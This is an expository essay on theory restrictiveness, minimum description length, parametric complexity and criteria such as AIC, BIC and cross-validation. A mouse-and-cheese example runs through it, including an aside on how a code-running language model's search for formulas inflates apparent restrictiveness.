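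Fudenberg and colleagues accept that no single set of possible data is correct, and they choose the set according to what they already know about a model. Under prospect theory, for example, better lotteries always have higher values, so they admit only data with this property and ask what else the theory rules out. In the 2020 version of the paper, they compare this to calculating the power of a statistical test, where the analyst also uses background knowledge to decide which alternatives matter.

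One reason to give every admissible data set equal weight is that it leaves the analyst less room to pick weights that favour a preferred theory. An axiom that treats all admissible data sets alike also leads to equal weighting, and anyone who rejects the axiom can use weights from a prior. But the analyst must still choose a scale, since data sets that are uniform in certainty equivalents are not uniform in, say, their logarithms.

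Small changes also made little difference to the results. When Fudenberg and colleagues tried 100 slightly different weightings, prospect theory's restrictiveness stayed between 0.27 and 0.32. When they dropped the rule about better lotteries, it was 0.29, because the baseline's errors grew along with the theory's. The choice of lotteries mattered much more. Restrictiveness rose to 0.57 for a set with three possible prizes and 0.83 for a set with six, so the same theory can rule out much more behaviour in one experiment than in another.

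A larger change to the random data had a larger effect. In *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) replace the 25 fixed lotteries with a continuous range and draw random certainty equivalents that vary smoothly across it. The restrictiveness of prospect theory then falls to about 0.12. The two parameters that distort probabilities still add more flexibility than the one that distorts money, so comparisons between theories on the same data seem more trustworthy than the absolute figures.

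Economists who use prospect theory already have a good idea of what its parameters should be, and Einsiedler argues that this knowledge should count as part of the theory. She draws parameter values from a distribution based on earlier studies and predicts people's answers without any fitting. Prospect theory keeps 66% of the completeness it has when fitted, and disappointment aversion keeps 3%. With these distributions included, the two theories are about equally restrictive, so prospect theory no longer has to be more flexible to predict better. Like sealing the mouse's list in an envelope before the first trial, this method fixes the theory in advance, but it is possible only where earlier studies exist.

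### The flexibility of a search

A very flexible search can produce a simple theory. Fudenberg, Gao and You test this by asking a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to write a program that predicts certainty equivalents from a sample of lotteries. The model either writes the program without running any code or, in a setup they call the agent, can run code for up to 20 rounds before answering. Completeness on real answers is almost the same in both setups (0.988 without running code and 0.989 for the agent), but with samples of 100 lotteries, restrictiveness is 0.328 without running code and 0.025 for the agent.

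On the real answers, both arrangements produced formulas from the same family as prospect theory every time. On simulated answers, the agent chose such formulas only 10% of the time and otherwise found another formula that fitted. Its final formula for the real data therefore looks restrictive on its own, even though the procedure that produced it could have fitted almost anything. The same problem arises when a person tries one goal after another until a short one fits the behaviour.

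The arrangement without code has a higher restrictiveness figure partly because it fitted the data poorly. Many of its programs used only some of the 100 observations, and when the researchers let the model think for longer, restrictiveness fell to 0.087 with no loss of completeness. Restrictiveness can be high either because a theory excludes behaviour or because a procedure fails to learn from data. The completeness figures may also be partly due to the models having seen the public data before.

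### Weighing fit against flexibility

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang report restrictiveness and completeness separately, and rank one model above another only when it does better on both. That leaves many pairs unranked, including prospect theory and disappointment aversion. In the 2020 version they also suggest a single score, *r* − (1 − completeness), which is a theory's error on random data minus its error on real data. With the published figures, prospect theory scores 0.28 − 0.05 = 0.23, while disappointment aversion scores 0.47 − 0.73 = −0.26 because it fits random choices better than people's actual choices.

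Subtraction gives a point of fit the same weight as a point of restrictiveness, and Fudenberg and colleagues let the analyst decide whether that weighting is right. The minimum description length principle fixes the weighting by measuring both in bits. Its penalty for flexibility, called parametric complexity, also depends on how well a family of hypotheses could have fitted all the data sets that did not occur.

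## The minimum description length principle

Chris Wallace and David Boulton were already weighing fit against complexity in bits in 1968, when they published the first of a series of papers from which Wallace and his co-workers developed a method called minimum message length. Rissanen's first paper on minimum description length came ten years later. Grünwald writes that Rissanen knew of Wallace's work by then but had reached his own ideas mostly independently. Rissanen drew on Andrei Kolmogorov's theory of the shortest program that prints a given sequence, and on an early criterion by Hirotugu Akaike for choosing between statistical models. Rissanen's first version described data in two parts. The theory of parametric complexity took its present form only in 1996.

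### The two-part code

A two-part code first states a hypothesis *H* and then states the data *D* with the hypothesis's help. The best hypothesis is the one with the smallest total

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*),

where *L*(*H*) is the code length of the hypothesis and *L*(*D* | *H*) that of the data once the receiver knows *H*.

The second part is easy to define if the hypothesis gives a probability to every possible data set, because the code length is then −log2 of the probability of the data. An objective alone gives no such probabilities. "The mouse wants the cheese" becomes a usable hypothesis only when we add an error rate, which is the probability that the mouse goes the wrong way on a trial. With an error rate of 0.2, each move towards the cheese costs −log2 0.8 = 0.322 bits, and each move away costs −log2 0.2 = 2.322 bits. The mouse's 80 hits and 20 misses therefore cost

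80 × 0.322 + 20 × 2.322 = 72.2 bits.

The misses are only a fifth of the moves but take up nearly two thirds of the message. The message is always shortest when the error rate equals the observed share of misses, as it does here.

Grünwald argues that these are the only reasonable code lengths for the second part. If we gave *H* the code lengths that belong to another hypothesis *H*′, and *H*′ were true, the encoded data would usually be shorter under *H*. We would then wrongly favour *H*, and more data would strengthen the mistake.

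There is no similar argument for the first part. The crudest form of the principle allows any code for hypotheses, provided that the code stays the same as the sample grows. For many kinds of hypotheses, the two-part code will then eventually select a true hypothesis that has a codeword, because the bits it saves on the data will outweigh any fixed extra length in its codeword. But how much data this takes depends on the code, and we may have only 100 trials.

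Even the error rate can be coded in several ways. If sender and receiver agree on 101 possible rates (0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1), naming one takes log2 101 = 6.7 bits, and the total for the mouse's record is 78.9 bits. If they agree on only nine rates, from 0.1 to 0.9, naming one takes 3.2 bits, and the total is 75.4 bits. This is partly luck, since the best rate, 0.2, is one of the nine. With the ten rates 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on, the nearest rates are off by 0.05, and the total is 76.5 bits. So missing the best rate by 0.05 adds about one bit, while listing rates to the nearest hundredth instead of the nearest tenth adds over three.

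A hundred trials are too few to distinguish an error rate of 0.20 from one of 0.21. In general, *n* observations determine a parameter (an adjustable number in a hypothesis) to within roughly 1/√*n*, so only about √*n* values are worth listing. Specifying one of them takes about half of log2 *n* bits.

Counting the bits needed to state a hypothesis limits how elaborate it can be. Grünwald's main example is the Markov chain, in which the probability of each symbol depends on the few symbols before it. Suppose the mouse's chance of going to the cheese depends on what it did on the last *k* trials. There are 2^*k* possible runs of *k* hits and misses, and each needs its own probability. If we choose *k* by fit alone, we usually end up with a *k* so large that the chain gives the observed sequence probability 1 and just restates the mouse's list of moves. With 100 trials, stating each probability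 takes about 3.3 bits. A chain with *k* = 5 has 32 probabilities, which take over 100 bits to state, more than the whole record would take without any hypothesis.

The code for the goal itself is a bigger problem. Before the first trial, a hostile analyst could assign "wants the cheese" a codeword of 30 bits, and the explanation would then need more bits than the chance hypothesis, however we handled the error rate. Rissanen's later work removes much of this arbitrariness for parameters such as the error rate by coding a whole family of hypotheses at once.

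### One code for a whole family

The sender would get the shortest message by choosing the error rate after seeing the record, but the receiver couldn't decode that message without knowing which rate the sender had used. No single code can match the best rate's message length on every possible record. Such a code would have to give each record at least as much probability as that record's best rate does, and these probabilities add up to more than 1.

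A universal code uses nearly as few bits on every record as the family member that fits that record best. The name "universal" is slightly misleading, because if every member of the family describes the data badly, so will the code. The regret of a code on a record is the number of extra bits it uses compared with the best member. For our mouse, the best member uses 72.2 bits, so a code that uses 75.4 has a regret of 3.2 bits.

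The two-part code is one kind of universal code. If it assigns codewords of equal length to *M* hypotheses, its regret relative to them is log2 *M* bits on every record.

A Bayesian mixture instead averages the probabilities that all the members give to the record, using weights fixed in advance. It is never longer than a two-part code based on the same weights, because a sum of positive numbers is at least as large as any one of them. If we weight all error rates from 0 to 1 equally, a record with *h* hits in *n* trials has the probability

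1 / ((*n* + 1) × C(*n*, *h*)),

where C(*n*, *h*) is the number of ways to choose which *h* of the *n* trials are hits. Our mouse's record therefore costs log2(101 × C(100, 80)) = 75.5 bits. Of these, log2 101 = 6.7 bits specify how many hits there were, out of 101 possible numbers, and the other 68.9 specify which trials they were.

We can also build a universal code from predictions made one trial at a time. Before each trial, we calculate the probability of a hit from the earlier trials alone, and afterwards we pay −log2 of the probability we gave to what happened. One simple rule is to predict a hit with probability

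(hits so far + 1) / (trials so far + 2).

The first prediction is 1/2, so the first move takes 1 bit to encode. If that move is a hit, the next prediction is 2/3, and a second hit takes 0.58 bits while a miss takes 1.58. Over the mouse's 100 trials the total is again 75.5 bits, whatever order the hits came in, because this rule gives each record the same probability as the equally weighted mixture does. The code length of a record therefore also measures how well it was predicted, with each prediction using only earlier data. Grünwald gives this as one reason to trust the principle, since a family that compresses data well has also predicted unseen data well.

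These codes have different regrets on different records. The normalised maximum likelihood code, which Yuri Shtarkov proposed in 1987, has the same regret on all of them. It starts with the probability that each possible record gets from the member that fits it best. These probabilities add up to more than 1, so the code divides each by their sum to get a probability distribution. Its regret on every record is log2 of that sum. Any other distribution gives at least one record a lower probability, and so has a larger regret there. Shtarkov's code therefore has the smallest possible worst-case regret.

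For a mouse with 80 hits the choice of code hardly matters, but for a mouse that never misses it matters more. These are the code lengths in bits:

| Code for the cheese family | 80 hits in 100 | 100 hits in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best error rate, chosen afterwards (not a real code) | 72.2 | 0 |
| Two-part code with nine rates, 0.1 to 0.9 | 75.4 | 18.4 |
| Mixture, all rates weighted equally | 75.5 | 6.7 |
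| Normalised maximum likelihood | 75.9 | 3.7 |

The nine-rate code does badly on the perfect mouse because it has no rate below 0.1. Normalised maximum likelihood gives a slightly longer description of our mouse's record than the other codes do, because it is designed to also do well on records that didn't occur.

### Parametric complexity

The constant regret of the normalised maximum likelihood code is the family's parametric complexity:

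log2 of the sum, over all possible data sets *y*, of *P*(*y* | the member that fits *y* best).

*Foundation of Calculating Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Continuous Probability Models* (2024) defines it equivalently as the smallest constant we can add to all of a family's best-fit lengths so that they satisfy the Kraft inequality and can be used as code lengths.

A family with one member has a complexity of 0, because the probabilities of all the data sets under a single hypothesis add up to 1. Adding members can only raise the sum, but a new member that closely resembles an old one raises it little. Grünwald therefore interprets the sum as roughly the number of distinguishable hypotheses in the family. If a family has *M* members and there are enough data to tell them all apart, its complexity is log2 *M*. With fewer data, some members are easily mistaken for others, and the complexity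 is lower.

The cheese family contains infinitely many error rates, but over 100 trials the sum is only about 13.2, so the family's complexity is 3.7 bits. For ten trials, *Introduction to minimum message length inference* (2022) gives a complexity of 2.22 bits.

The family of all 2^100 lists of moves can fit any record perfectly, because every possible record has a list that gives it probability 1. The sum is therefore 2^100, and the complexity is exactly 100 bits. We get this figure without deciding how to write down a list or whether one list is simpler than another.

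When there are many data points, a formula gives approximately the same result without adding up all the data sets. For a family with *k* parameters and *n* observations, the complexity is about

(*k*/2) log2(*n*/2π) + log2 ∫ √(det *I*(*θ*)) d*θ*.

The first term adds about half of log2 *n* bits for each parameter, for the reason given above. The second term depends on the functional form, meaning how the parameters enter the equations. *I*(*θ*) is the Fisher information, which measures how quickly the predictions change as *θ* changes. Where it is large, a small change in a parameter makes a noticeably different hypothesis. The integral adds this up over the range of the parameters, so it measures how many noticeably different hypotheses the family contains. Its value does not depend on how we label the hypotheses, so it would be the same if we described the mouse by its odds of missing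 instead of its error rate.

For the mouse, *k* is 1, the Fisher information is 1/(*θ*(1 − *θ*)), and the integral is π. The formula gives 2.00 + 1.65 = 3.65 bits, close to the exact 3.72. Grünwald's tutorial uses *θ*(1 − *θ*) in place of its reciprocal, which would make the complexity over ten trials about −1 bit. This is impossible, since the sum can't be less than 1.

For some families the sum is infinite. This happens for a bell curve with an unknown mean, because the mean can be any number and so every data set has a curve centred on it. One remedy is to restrict the range of the parameters. Another is what Grünwald and Roos call a luckiness function, a set of weights that favours some members of the family and gives a shorter code if the data suit them. Either way, the analyst's choice affects the penalty. The sum is finite for the mouse, which has only finitely many possible records.

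### Equal numbers of parameters, unequal flexibility

Two laws of perception show why the functional form matters. Both relate the physical intensity *x* of a stimulus, such as the brightness of a lamp, to the strength *y* of the sensation. Apart from random error, they are

Fechner's law: *y* = *a* ln(*x* + *b*)

Stevens's law: *y* = *a* *x*^*b*

Fechner's and Stevens's laws each have two parameters, *a* and *b*, but Fechner's curve can only flatten as the stimulus grows stronger. RIT's *Stevens' Power Law* explains that Stevens's curve flattens if *b* is below 1 and steepens if *b* is above 1. It is a straight line when *b* = 1.

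Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt (2000), in *Counting probability distributions*, tested how this flexibility affects comparisons by fit. According to Grünwald, they generated many samples of four data points from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens's law fitted better in 67% of them, so choosing the law with the closer fit would usually have given the wrong answer. Counting parameters would not have helped. The penalty for parametric complexity is larger for Stevens's law, so Fechner's is preferred whenever the two fit equally well. The size of the penalty depends on the range of curves allowed. In these experiments the exponent *b* had to be below 3, and a higher limit would have increased the penalty for Stevens's law.

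Myung, Pitt and colleagues, in *The Use of MDL to Select among Computational Models of Cognition*, give clearer figures for another pair of models. Both predict how people combine two cues, such as the sight and the sound of a speaker, when they sort stimuli into categories. Each cue has a strength between 0 and 1 as evidence for a category. The linear integration model takes the average of the two strengths, *θ* and *λ*, as the probability of choosing the category. The fuzzy logical model of perception uses

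*θλ* / (*θλ* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *λ*)).

If both strengths are 0.9, the linear model predicts a probability of 0.9 and the fuzzy model predicts 0.99. The two models have the same number of parameters, but their complexities differ by 12.6 bits, which means the fuzzy model has about 6,248 distinguishable hypotheses for every one in the linear model.

Myung and colleagues then generated artificial data from each model and tested how often each selection method identified the model that had produced them. With samples of size 20 from the linear model, AIC and BIC, which penalise only the number of parameters, chose the fuzzy model 51% of the time, while minimum description length never did. However, its larger penalty led it to choose the linear model for 11% of the fuzzy model's samples, an error that AIC and BIC never made. With samples of size 150, minimum description length was right every time,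 while AIC and BIC still chose the fuzzy model for 17% of the linear model's samples.

The penalty also applies to a statistical counterpart of the tailor-made goal, a model with one parameter per measurement. In *Applications of MDL to Selected Families of Models*, Hanson and Fu generated 256 noisy measurements of a constant and fitted them with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 constants. The model with 256 constants fits perfectly, but the model with one constant gave the shortest total description. When the data came from two or four constants, the model with the correct number again gave the shortest description.

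The perfect model scored slightly better than models with somewhat fewer constants, though those should have been no worse as explanations. Hanson and Fu call this advantage illusory, since the overfitted models all described new samples very badly. They used the approximate formula, which assumes many data points per parameter and is least reliable for a model with only one data point per parameter. For the mouse, we can avoid this problem by calculating the code lengths exactly.

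### Scoring the mouse

Suppose before the first trial we listed four goals the mouse might have, say the cheese, the left end, the right end and the darker end. Naming one of the four takes 2 bits. We use the mixture that weights all error rates equally, so the code length of the moves already includes the bits for the error rate.

| Explanation | Bits for the goal | Bits for the moves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
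| Moves at random | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Wants the cheese and sometimes errs | 2 | 75.5 | 77.5 |
| Wants exactly these 100 moves | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Strictly, the message should also begin with a codeword for which of the three kinds of explanation it uses. If these codewords are equally long, this adds 1.6 bits to every row and doesn't affect the comparison between rows.

The cheese explanation saves 22.5 bits. If the mouse moved at random, the chance of this code, fixed in advance, saving that much would be less than one in five million.

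The tailor-made goal explains every move but doesn't shorten the total description, because the information it removes from the description of the moves reappears in the description of the goal. The same would happen with any other record, so writing down a list after the fact can't do better than chance.

Predicting one trial at a time gives the same result. After 36 trials, half of the lists that fit so far continue with "left" and half with "right", so the best prediction gives each a probability of 1/2, and the 37th move takes 1 bit to encode. The same is true of every other trial in the 100, but the cheese explanation soon predicts hits with a probability near 0.8.

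The penalty doesn't rule out any goal, even one of making 100 particular moves. Suppose the trainer's sealed list had been one of our four goals and the mouse had matched it perfectly. Naming the list would have taken 2 bits and describing 100 error-free moves 6.7, for a total of 8.7. Stating the same goal takes 100 bits if it could have been any list, but only 2 if it was one of four candidates chosen beforehand.

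We can now also calculate whether adding exceptions improves an explanation, which we couldn't judge by intuition. "It wants the cheese, except on trials 12, 31 and 58" turns three misses into correct predictions. With 17 misses left, encoding the moves takes 69.2 bits, 6.3 fewer than before. But there are 161,700 ways to choose three trials out of 100, so specifying the exceptions takes 17.3 bits, which makes the full description 11 bits longer than it is without them.

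If we list all twenty misses as exceptions and drop the error rate, it takes 6.7 bits to specify how many exceptions there are and 68.9 to specify which trials they are. The total is 75.5 bits, exactly what the plain cheese explanation uses to encode the same misses as errors, so calling them exceptions saves nothing. The same method can state the complete list of moves in fewer than 100 bits, by describing it as the cheese's positions with twenty of them reversed. But this description is shorter only because the mouse usually went to the cheese, so the saving supports the cheese explanation and gives no further support to the list.

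Exceptions that follow a rule take far fewer bits to describe. If the misses had fallen on every fifth trial, we could have specified the interval (one of 100 possibilities, 6.6 bits) and the first exception (one of five trials, 2.3 bits). The moves would then contain no errors and take 6.7 bits. With the 2 bits for the goal, the total would be under 18 bits, about 60 fewer than for the plain cheese explanation.

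With few trials, even the right goal may not shorten the description. If the mouse had made 8 hits in 10 trials, its moves would have taken log2(11 × C(10, 8)) = 8.95 bits to describe. Adding the 2 bits for the goal gives 10.95, so the cheese explanation is longer than the chance explanation, which takes 10. With 12 hits in 15 trials, the cheese explanation takes 12.83 + 2 = 14.83 bits, slightly fewer than the 15 for chance. The hit rate is 80% in both cases, but every five trials at that rate save about 1.4 bits on the moves, while the number of bits needed to name the goal stays fixed and the number needed to state the error rate grows slowly.

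Such narrow results depend on details of the code. Our mixture includes error rates above one half, which describe a mouse that mostly avoids the cheese. If we had excluded them beforehand, the cheese explanation would have been about one bit shorter, and the ten-trial comparison would have been a tie at 10 bits. For the full 100 trials, the same change would have increased the winning margin only from 22.5 to 23.5 bits. Grünwald measures confidence in the choice between two explanations by the difference between their code lengths, and a difference of a bit or less justifies very little confidence.

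The number of goals on the list matters too. Someone who tries out goals after seeing the record should count every goal they would have accepted when working out how many bits it takes to name one. The cheese explanation saves 24.5 bits over 100 trials before we add any for naming the goal, so it would still have beaten chance if the cheese had been one of 23 million goals with codes of equal length. After 12 hits in 15 trials, it would have beaten chance with a list of four goals but not with five.

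## AIC, BIC, Bayesian evidence and cross-validation compared

Statisticians choosing between models calculate AIC or BIC more often than code length, and standard statistical software reports both. Each criterion starts with the fit of the best model in a family and adds a penalty for every adjustable parameter. For the mouse, both criteria favour the cheese explanation over chance, as code length does. But neither formula accounts for how many goals somebody considered before settling on the cheese, which matters a great deal when the goals come from a search.

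### AIC

The Akaike information criterion is

AIC = −2 ln *P* + 2*d*,

where *P* is the probability that the family's best-fitting member gives to the data, and *d* is the number of adjustable parameters. Lower is better. Dividing by 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, converts the result to bits.

AIC estimates how well the fitted model will predict new data from the same source. The fit to the old data overstates this, because the same data were used to choose the parameters and to score them. Zhang, Yang and Ding (2023), in *Information criteria for model selection*, derive the size of the correction, assuming a large sample and a model family that contains the true distribution. On average, fitting one parameter raises ln *P* for the old data half a unit above what the true value would give, and lowers ln *P* for an equally large new sample by half a unit. The gap is one unit per parameter, and the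 penalty in AIC is 2 per parameter because AIC doubles both the fit and the correction.

Suppose a mouse moves at random, and each move succeeds with probability 1/2. Using this true rate, any record of 100 moves takes 100 bits to encode. If we instead fit a rate to the record afterwards, encoding the record takes about 99.3 bits on average, but encoding the next 100 moves with that fitted rate takes about 100.7. The difference of 1.4 bits is AIC's penalty for one parameter, which doesn't depend on the number of moves.

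For our mouse's 80 hits, AIC is 72.2 + 1.4 = 73.6 bits. This can't be a code length, because any code for the cheese family uses at least 3.7 bits more than the best error rate on some record. AIC measures the bits needed for prediction after we have learned from the whole sample, whereas a code length also includes the extra bits used while learning. After *i* trials, a fitted rate uses about 1/(2*i*) natural units more per prediction than the true rate. Over *n* trials, this adds up to roughly half of ln *n*, which is half of BIC's penalty per parameter.

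### Bayesian evidence and BIC

The evidence for a family is the probability it gives to the data when we average over its parameters:

evidence = ∫ *P*(data | *θ*) *w*(*θ*) d*θ*,

where *w* is a prior, a set of weights fixed in advance. This is the Bayesian mixture from the previous section, so −log2 of the evidence is exactly a code length. With equal weights on all error rates, it is 75.5 bits for our mouse.

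The evidence is the probability of the data under the best-fitting member, multiplied by an Occam factor, which is roughly the share of the prior's range that still fits the data well. For the mouse, the standard error of the error rate is 0.04. The rates that fit well are equivalent to an interval about 2.5 times as wide, or 0.10, out of a range of 1. The Occam factor is therefore about 0.10, which adds 3.3 bits to the 72.2 for the best fit. The penalty is large when a parameter could have taken many values and the data rule out nearly all of them.

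Grünwald and Roos point out that this argument against overfitting doesn't require averaging over a prior, because any single distribution that represents the family would work.

The well-fitting interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so each parameter eventually adds half of log2 *n* bits. The Bayesian information criterion keeps only this growing part of the penalty:

BIC = −2 ln *P* + *d* ln *n*.

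BIC approximates −2 times the natural logarithm of the evidence, and Zhang and colleagues derive the same formula from a two-part code that encodes each parameter to a precision of about 1/√*n*. In bits, BIC is 75.5 for our mouse, almost the same as the evidence. This is partly luck, since the terms that BIC drops happen to cancel here. For a mouse with 100 hits out of 100, BIC's penalty is still 3.3 bits, but the evidence's penalty is 6.7. Grünwald and Roos give the approximation only for data whose best-fitting parameters stay away from the edges of their range, and this mouse's best-fitting error rate of zero is at the edge.

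### Minimum message length

Wallace's minimum message length uses a prior too, but it picks a single hypothesis and states it to a limited precision. For one parameter, an approximation that Wallace and Freeman published in 1987 gives a message length in bits of

−log2 *P*(data | *θ*) − log2 (*w*(*θ*) × *δ*) + 0.72,

where *δ* = √(12/*I*) is the width of the interval within which the message places the parameter, and *I* is the Fisher information in the whole sample. The 0.72 bits are the average cost of rounding. A wider interval would take fewer bits to name but would make the rounding more costly.

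For our mouse, *δ* is about 0.14. Naming an interval of that width takes 2.8 bits, which brings the total to 75.8 bits, about a quarter of a bit more than the evidence. The extra length lets the message specify an error rate, which the mixture doesn't do. Hansen and Yu, in *Model Selection and the Principle of Minimum Description Length*, identify reliance on two-part codes as a difference between Wallace's method and Rissanen's, which also allows mixtures and other one-part codes.

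### Cross-validation

Cross-validation fits a model to part of the data and scores its predictions of the rest, usually repeating this with different splits. In the leave-one-out version, we predict each of the mouse's moves from the other 99. When we leave out a hit, 79 of the other 99 moves are hits, so the hit adds 0.33 bits to the total. When we leave out a miss, 19 of the other 99 are misses, so the miss adds 2.38 bits. The total is 73.7 bits, close to AIC's 73.6. Under some conditions, the two methods become equivalent in large samples.

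Leave-one-out scores are not code lengths, because they predict each move from the other 99, which a receiver decoding the first move doesn't have yet. Predicting each move only from earlier ones gives a real code, which takes 75.5 bits. Grünwald and Roos describe minimum description length as similar to cross-validation, with "cross" replaced by "forward".

| Criterion | Penalty for the error rate, in bits | Total for 80 hits in 100 |
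|---|---|---|
| AIC | 1.4 | 73.6 |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 1.5 | 73.7 |
| BIC | 3.3 | 75.5 |
| Bayesian evidence, equal weights | 3.3 | 75.5 |
| Minimum message length | 3.6 | 75.8 |
| Normalised maximum likelihood | 3.7 | 75.9 |

How cross-validation behaves depends on the proportion of data held out, and no single proportion works well in general. Zhang and colleagues report that cross-validation behaves like BIC if the test set takes up nearly all the data as the sample grows. A needless parameter then has to be estimated from few observations, so it does more harm, and the large test set makes that harm easy to detect.

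Cross-validation can detect an objective tailored to the data, but only if we repeat the tailoring for each split. A list of moves copied from 99 trials has no entry for the missing one, so it predicts that trial no better than a coin flip, and the total loss over all 100 held-out trials is 100 bits. If we instead copy the list from all 100 trials and leave out one trial at a time only to estimate the error rate, the list appears to predict perfectly.

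### Finding the true model and predicting well

A selection method is consistent if, when one of the listed models is true, the probability of choosing it approaches 1 as the data grow. If several listed models contain the truth, the smallest counts as the true one. BIC is consistent and AIC is not. For example, we can compare chance with the cheese family, which includes mice that avoid cheese, on mice that move at random. After 100 trials, AIC wrongly prefers the cheese family for 13% of these mice and BIC for 4%. After 10,000 trials, the figures are about 16% and 0.2%. More data don't help AIC here because its penalty is fixed and the improvement from fitting noise stays about the same size.

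AIC does better than BIC when no candidate model is true but larger ones come ever closer to the truth. Zhang and colleagues give the example of fitting polynomials to an exponential curve. No polynomial is correct, so the sensible aim is to predict nearly as well as the best polynomial available at each sample size. AIC achieves this in large samples, while BIC tends to choose polynomials that are too simple. *Counterexamples to parsimony and BIC* gives pairs of regression models in which BIC almost certainly selects the one with fewer parameters in large samples, although the other predicts better.

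Even when a listed model is true, BIC can predict badly if the truth is close to a simpler model. Suppose a mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.6 and does so in 60 of 100 trials. BIC selects the chance model, which assigns probability 1/2. Its expected log loss is 0.029 bits per trial higher than that of the true probability, whereas a rate fitted to 100 trials adds only about 0.007 bits on average. With more data, BIC can detect weaker preferences, but the loss from those it can still miss shrinks more slowly than the loss from fitting the rate. BIC's worst-case excess loss therefore exceeds the best achievable by a factor that grows like ln *n*.

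Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that any consistent criterion must have a worst-case prediction error that shrinks more slowly than the best possible rate. When the penalty per parameter depends only on sample size, this is because consistency requires the penalty to grow without limit as data accumulate, while the best worst-case rate requires it to stay bounded. Yang also showed that averaging models by their Bayesian weights, instead of selecting one, does not achieve the best rate either.

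But the conflict can be made very small. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) compared two simple models of the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. One predicts each character from the character before it, and the other from the two before it. The simpler model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters and built up a lead of about 40,000 bits. The more complex model predicted better from then on, but its total code length caught up only at about 310,000 characters. Between those points, comparing total code lengths still favoured the simpler model, even though it was now predicting worse.

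Their remedy, the switch distribution, is a code that can start with the simpler model and change to the more complex one later, with prior weights on when the change occurs. They proved that choosing models with this code is consistent under certain conditions. In *Almost the Best of Three Worlds*, van der Pas and Grünwald (2014) later proved that, for two nested families of a common kind, the resulting criterion is within a factor of about ln ln *n* of the best worst-case rate. At a million observations, ln *n* is 13.8 and ln ln *n* is 2.6.

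Yang's theorem concerns the worst case over all possible truths at each sample size. Predicting almost as well as the best listed model is easier for any one fixed truth, and methods with that goal can combine the strengths of AIC and BIC. In *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012), Liu and Yang use the data to judge whether a listed model is effectively true, then apply BIC if it is and AIC if not. Another method, the bridge criterion, adds a smaller penalty for each additional parameter than for the one before, so the penalty rises steeply among small models, as in BIC, and more gently among large ones, as in AIC.

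### The search that parameter counts leave out

All this concerns how much to charge for an adjustable number such as the error rate. Choosing the goal itself is another matter. These are the scores for our mouse:

| Explanation | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0 | 138.6 | 138.6 |
| Wants the cheese and sometimes errs | 1 | 102.1 | 104.7 |
| Wants exactly these 100 moves | 0 | 0 | 0 |

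AIC favours the cheese over chance by 36.5 and BIC by 33.9. The BIC difference is equivalent to 24.5 bits, the same as the mixture code saved before we added any bits for naming the goal. But the tailor-made list gets a perfect score on both. It has no adjustable numbers once someone has written it down, and neither formula penalises it for having been chosen from 2^100 possible lists.

If we counted each entry as a parameter, the list would lose badly. Counting exceptions as parameters is less reliable. Adding "except on trials 12, 31 and 58" to the cheese explanation lowers −2 ln *P* by 8.9. The three extra parameters add 6 to AIC and 13.8 to BIC, so the exceptions improve the AIC score but worsen the BIC score. Yet listing all twenty misses as exceptions improves the BIC score, from 104.7 for the plain cheese explanation to 92.1, though the code lengths for these two were equal. The derivations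 of AIC and BIC assume parameters that vary smoothly, whereas trial numbers are discrete.

The omission also matters for ordinary goals when there are few data. With 8 hits in 10 trials, AIC still favours the cheese over chance by 1.9, and BIC by 1.6. The evidence also favours the cheese, because the data are about twice as probable under the cheese family as under chance. In the previous section, the cheese explanation was longer than chance only because of the 2 bits for naming one of four goals. BIC omits these bits, and so does the evidence unless we also give each goal a prior probability.

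Searching among possible goals can quickly mislead. Suppose we test randomly moving mice for several goals, such as reaching the darker end or the warmer end, and the goals' locations vary independently from trial to trial. The table gives the percentage of mice for which at least one goal scores better than chance after 100 trials.

| Goals tried | Bits to name one | AIC | BIC | BIC with the naming bits added |
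|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 13% | 4% | 4% |
| 4 | 2 | 44% | 13% | 3% |
| 20 | 4.3 | 94% | 51% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 100% | 100% | 1% |

With 20 candidate goals, BIC attributes a goal to about half of the mice, although none of them has one. Naming one of *M* goals in a code with equal-length codewords takes log2 *M* bits. This penalty rises by only one bit each time the number of candidates doubles, but it is enough to keep false attributions rare.

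Corrections for multiple testing work in nearly the same way. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, *M*, or equivalently multiplies each *p*-value by *M*. On a logarithmic scale, this raises the required evidence by log2 *M* bits. For example, a randomly moving mouse has a 5.5% probability of making at least 8 hits in 10, which becomes 22% after correction for four goals. Giving some goals shorter codewords corresponds to giving them a larger share of the permitted error rate, and we must choose either before seeing the data. The main difference is that Bonferroni starts from a chosen error rate, such as 5%, whereas a comparison of code lengths has no such threshold.

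Both methods penalise complexity too heavily when different goals can predict the same behaviour. The left end and the right end count as two goals, but a mouse that wants the left end and errs 20% of the time makes each move with the same probability as one that wants the right end and errs 80% of the time.

Regression analysts face a similar problem when they choose a few useful variables from many candidates. Zhang and colleagues call the penalty for finding the best subset a "searching price", and report that it can exceed the penalty for estimating the parameters. Extended BIC adds up to twice the natural logarithm of the number of subsets of the chosen size. For three variables out of 100, the maximum addition is equivalent to 17.3 bits, the same as for naming three exceptional trials out of 100.

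These penalties depend on how we divide the prior probability. If "moves at random" and each of the 20 goals had codewords of equal length, the bits for naming them would cancel, and we would again attribute goals to half of the mice that move at random. The penalty has an effect only because "moves at random" keeps a short codeword while the goals split the remaining prior probability. This seems right if we are unsure whether the mouse has any relevant goal, since thinking of more goals shouldn't make it more likely that it has one. Someone who already knows that the mouse wants one of the 20 things has no reason to give "moves at random" a shorter codeword.

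An observer can also search by choosing when to stop watching. Van der Pas and Grünwald cite a survey in which about 55% of psychologists admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. Anyone who watches a randomly moving mouse for long enough will reach a trial at which AIC favours the cheese explanation. With the mixture code, the probability that the cheese explanation ever saves 20 bits in describing such a mouse is at most about one in a million, however long the observer watches.

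## Why prefer the shorter description?

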